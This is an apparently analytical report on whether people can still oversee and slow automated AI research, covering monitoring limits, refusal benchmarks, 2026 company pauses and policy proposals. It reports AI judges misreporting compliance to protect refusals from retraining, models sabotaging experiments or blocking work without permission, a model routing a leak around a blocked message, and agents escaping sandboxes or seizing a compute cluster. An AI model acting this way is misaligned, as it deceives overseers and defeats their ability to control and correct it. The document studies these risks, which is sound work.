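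Fewer staff also means fewer potential whistleblowers. If each person who knows about a dangerous project has a 1% chance of warning outsiders, a warning is almost certain when 1,000 people know, 63% likely when 100 know, and about 10% likely when ten know. Real people influence one another and fear punishment, so a large staff protects the public less than this calculation suggests, as the long secrecy of the Soviet weapons programme showed.

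Skilled AI researchers are so scarce that Meta reportedly offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In the same article, Davidson estimates that fewer than a hundred people drive the field's biggest advances. If he is right, a few dozen people could slow AI research considerably by refusing to work on it. They would lose that power once a company could run thousands of AI systems that do research as well as they do.

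Secrecy slows dangerous research less than it did in 1940, when physicists learned from one another's papers. A company that withholds a dangerous method may keep it from rivals but can still use it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published almost nothing about how it built the model. Davidson expects companies to have more reason to hide their best systems once those systems do most of the research.

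### Could anyone read what the agents write?

Lermen uses four steps to reach the first section's estimate that AI agents would write about 10,000 times as much as people could read.

1. Ten thousand agents writing 1,000 tokens a second produce 10 million tokens a second.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they write 864 billion tokens a day, or about a trillion.
3. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours gets through 600,000 words a week. A thousand people read 600 million, which averages 86 million a day.
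4. If a word counts as one token, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people read.

The writing speed is the weakest assumption. Lermen took it from a demonstration by the chip maker NVIDIA, which ran Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 tokens a second for a single user. If a company ran thousands of larger models at once, each would probably write more slowly. Agents also spend time waiting for experiments to finish, although Lermen reasonably assumes that other agents would use the idle chips. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

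| Assumption | Tokens written for each word people can read |
|---|---|
| Lermen's figures | about 10,000 |
| Agents write 100 tokens a second | about 1,000 |
| Agents do as much work as 10,000 human researchers | about 60 |

The last row uses the estimate by Chan and colleagues that a model spends about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. By that measure, the agents in Lermen's estimate would do the work of about 1.7 million researchers. A thousand people could not read everything that 1.7 million human colleagues wrote either, so the difficulty comes mainly from the amount of research, not from anything specific to AI. Even in the last row, people could read less than 2% of the output. Lermen expects the gap to widen about a hundredfold by September 2030 if the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI chips and the number of readers stays the same.

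Reading a small random sample of the agents' transcripts would reveal a widespread problem but almost certainly miss a rare act of sabotage. Suppose the agents produce a million transcripts a day and people read 100 of them. In the Hugging Face attack, about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. At that rate, the chance that the sample would include none is less than one in a thousand, though a reader would still have to recognise a false entry. But if only ten of the million transcripts showed an agent planting a hidden flaw in a new model, the chance of seeing any of them would be about 0.1%.

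Companies try to catch rare acts with AI systems that read everything and pass suspicious cases to people. Many of these monitors depend on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Lermen points out that models do not always write down their reasoning, and that some researchers are developing models that reason without words because this may be more efficient. An automated researcher told to improve efficiency might adopt such a method and make itself harder to monitor. People also tend to stop checking a process that has worked well for a while.

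Monitors can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the repairs.

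An AI monitor may also favor the system it is checking. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused to follow instructions on ethical grounds. The judges' only task was to say whether the model had complied. They were also told that the company would use the "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to refuse in this way.

Five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of their attempts, and some wrote that they wanted to protect the refusals. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that an honest answer would no longer train the refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced but did not eliminate the errors.

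Judges from other companies were wrong in only 1% to 14% of attempts. But Lynch and colleagues had picked refusals of a kind that tends to bias Claude models, and other models might be just as biased about something else. A company could therefore use judges from several developers, though this would not correct biases they shared.

### Losing the chance and the skill to notice danger

Chan and colleagues argue that people who take less part in AI research could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find problems. The opportunities would be lost first. A researcher who repairs a training program by hand may notice that the model behaves oddly, but would not have that chance if they only read a summary of the successful repair.

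Expertise would fade more slowly, since today's researchers learned by doing the work themselves. Supervision might therefore seem to work well for the first few years, until those researchers retired or fell behind. New experts would be hard to train if AI did all the simpler tasks that beginners learn from.

Reviewers can be useful without doing the research themselves. Robert Pollack saw the danger in Janet Mertz's experiment partly because it was not his own. People who supervise AI systems doing research might be similarly impartial, provided they still understood the work. Chan and colleagues doubt that oversight will get easier, since recent AI systems have been harder to oversee than earlier ones.

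### Would AI systems refuse?

Some AI systems already decline requests to help with scientific misconduct. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested 16 models from six developers on 270 scenarios, such as inventing data or hiding evidence that contradicts a result. It phrased each request in four ways, from blunt to disguised. A disguised request might ask for help strengthening a paper's story by playing down inconvenient findings. The table gives the average share of requests that the models refused.

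| Wording of the request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Most blunt | 79.4% |
| Blunt | 55.5% |
| Disguised | 45.4% |
| Most disguised | 28.3% |

Newer models generally refused more often than older ones from the same developer, but disguised requests still succeeded more often than blunt ones. Among the bluntest requests, models refused 90.5% when the user seemed not to know better, but only 71.6% when the user was under pressure and wanted a shortcut. Researchers usually excuse their own misconduct by citing pressure, so the models refused least often in the cases where a human colleague's objection would be most useful.

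Meguimtsop and colleagues relied on two AI judges to score the answers, though the judges agreed closely with human readers on a sample of 1,000. They tested single requests, not agents that work for days, and the test covered cheating in papers rather than research that could endanger the public. The refusal rates are evidence that models can apply a professional norm, but not that they would recognise a dangerous experiment.

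Even a high refusal rate may restrain research less than it seems to, because copies of one model tend to respond alike. If ten human researchers each independently had a 28.3% chance of refusing a request, the chance that at least one refused would be 96%. Ten copies of a model would mostly accept or reject the same wording together, so the chance that any refused would be much closer to 28%. A user could also reword the request and try again with a copy that did not remember the first attempt.

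Companies are also training models to persist. OpenAI reports that when its earlier models hit a technical limit, they stopped and went back to the user. A newer model built to work for long periods often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways out of its closed test environment. When the earlier models stopped to ask, a person had the chance to reconsider the work, even though the models weren't raising a moral objection.

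Some models do more than refuse. In the experiment that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged, other models often changed or blocked the work without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in seven and Claude Opus 4.8 in five. In another of these simulations, an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5 found signs that Anthropic was about to publish a misleading safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter, it tried to write to outside auditors. When the system blocked the message, it gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies.

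The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reports that the manager the model overruled was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, told the Bureau that nobody could say who was accountable for the leak, because the model had acted without instructions and supplied much of the employee's reason for acting. Maury Shenk, who runs the AI safety company Ordinary Wisdom, objected that researchers can build such a scenario to produce a chosen outcome, and that Anthropic benefits from making AI look dangerous.

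The frequencies partly support Shenk. Models sent confidential information outside the company by themselves in only nine of 260 runs, even though Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that would lead models to do this. The count leaves out cases where a model persuaded a person to send the information, because the researchers had no reliable way to score those.

Most people would approve of an AI overriding its managers to expose a false safety claim, but the same AI may also override them when it is wrong, and a company running thousands of copies would see the same mistake many times. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models must refuse illegal requests but may not act as enforcers or whistleblowers. Anthropic's rules for Claude likewise favour raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic action. These rules are sensible for systems that nobody can yet trust,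 but they leave refusal as an AI's main form of restraint. The company that wants the work done also controls the training that determines what its models refuse.

### What people stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work after agents broke into other organisations' systems. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task.

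| Company | Work that stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, and external hacking tests | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

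None of these pauses stopped a whole company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued in August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which is more accurate than calling it a pause in training. Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

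OpenAI's last pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause took 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A measure of capability that doubles every four months grows by about 6% in that time, so the pause did little to close the gap between capabilities and safeguards. But OpenAI used the time better than the physicists of 1939 used their three weeks. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked access to the internet.

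OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". No outsider has confirmed the size of that cost. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening as its models grew more capable, not simply a response to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI started the pauses only after its agents had entered systems they should not have.

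Before any public harm occurred, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Shelving a release protects the public from misuse, but it does not stop a company from using the model in its own research.

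A few senior people can decide to pause research, so an almost fully automated company could still pause. But those people would need to know that something was wrong, and in 2026 they relied on staff and outside researchers to investigate.

### Staff who speak up

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that the letter gives no specific evidence for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. IFP found good evidence that companies are automating their research quickly, but less evidence about how dangerous this would be.

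The letter is the largest sign that AI researchers share the worries of the biologists who called for a pause in 1974. But the biologists agreed to put off their own experiments, and signing the letter did not commit anyone to do the same. The signatories may reasonably believe that rivals would replace them if they stopped.

Others have left, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone, as NDTV reported that month. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face attack contributed to the resignation, which caught the attention of lawmakers. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, Coxon could explain the decision publicly and so had a better chance of persuading others. There is no sign that the resignation slowed Anthropic's research.

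Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. Balesni denies sharing company secrets and says a manager told him he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information.

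Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements who is right. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they say their dismissal is discouraging former colleagues from speaking. If they are right, OpenAI would lose part of its internal restraint even though it still employed many people.

### Competition

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The reasoning is that a cautious company that stops alone may only let a less cautious one take the lead.

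The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading company was two months or less ahead in early 2026. An 11-day pause would use up nearly a fifth of a two-month lead, and an eighteen-month wait for a safeguard would last nine times as long as the lead. Anthropic therefore has little reason under its new policy to pause for long on its own. It still halted some risky work that summer, so companies will accept short, partial delays without a formal promise.

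Automation would strengthen the pressure to continue. The first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage, and waiting for a person at any step would slow it down. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to remove people even from checks they think useful.

Company leaders have responded by asking for a slowdown that would bind everyone. Altman, Amodei, Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, who used to run Google DeepMind, have said they would support managing the pace of AI development. In September OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators more access. Giving that access barely slows them down, which may be why both companies could promise it without waiting for their rivals. A real slowdown would require each company, and each country, to verify that the others had slowed too.

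### What limits research without anyone's consent

AI systems that do research run on chips, which a company has to buy, house and power. Davidson considers the shortage of computing power the strongest reason to hope that an intelligence explosion would stop early. The shortage does limit research at any given moment, but the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate it grows about elevenfold in two years.

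Electricity and data centres take longer to build, so governments could use them to slow AI research directly. IFP warns against broad measures such as a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also hold back useful applications. It wants companies to identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. Past a set threshold, it says, they should move chips and staff from those projects to safety work or to products people can use. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. This is more precise than a general slowdown, but officials would have to choose good thresholds for dangers they may not have foreseen.

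Laboratory experiments, new supply chains and legal approvals would still delay new biological weapons or drugs, but not attacks on computers, which need only software.

Shortages have a serious weakness as a replacement for scientists' consciences because they slow safe and dangerous research alike, while a worried scientist can object to one experiment and carry on with the rest.

Laws can be selective, but legislators need to know what is happening. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either fail to cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report. They suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants. Data-centre operators could also prepare ways to pause particular research projects. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly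 designed system could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. It also wants companies and governments to develop equipment that can prove what a data centre is being used for. Such proof could partly substitute for the trust that the physicists of 1939 lacked, and it would make an agreement less dependent on whistleblowers.

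### Keeping a human decision in the process

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a "red line" under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help, but they did not settle what counts as approval. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the idea more practical in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The team included researchers at American and Chinese institutions, which matters because neither country is likely to accept limits that the other ignores.

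Clymer and colleagues recommend four measures and say the first two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering.

- The company's staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and why it believes they are safe, even if AI does the work.
- The company should be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power.
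- It should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from research accelerated by AI.
- It should protect its most important software from theft by outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves.

The last two should be ready before agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year using little extra computing power and help from only a handful of people. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never reach that point.

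They define the earlier threshold so that an outsider can roughly check it. A company has passed it when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If agents double the staff's output, removing them halves it, and laying off half the staff would normally reduce output by no more than that. Technical workers and Anthropic have reported productivity gains of 1.4 to about 4 times. These figures may be too high, but if they are right, some companies could already have passed the threshold.

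In the 2026 Hugging Face attack, which tested the second recommendation, a leading company could not promptly detect a serious misuse of its own computers. According to IFP, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own computing clusters, and OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack to conclude that its agents were probably responsible.

Human approval could still work if people reserved it for a few major decisions, such as starting a large training run, connecting agents to the internet or letting a new model begin designing its successor. Nobody can approve a trillion tokens a day, but people could consider each of these decisions properly. They would need enough time and authority to say no, and evidence that did not come only from the AI systems they were judging. Their approval would provide little restraint if AI wrote the summary and recommended approval, and the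 company would lose its lead by waiting.

None of the recommendations is binding, and Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action. They estimate that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that began in December 2026 would not have most of them ready until after December 2028. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predicting that AI research will be fully automated around 2028.
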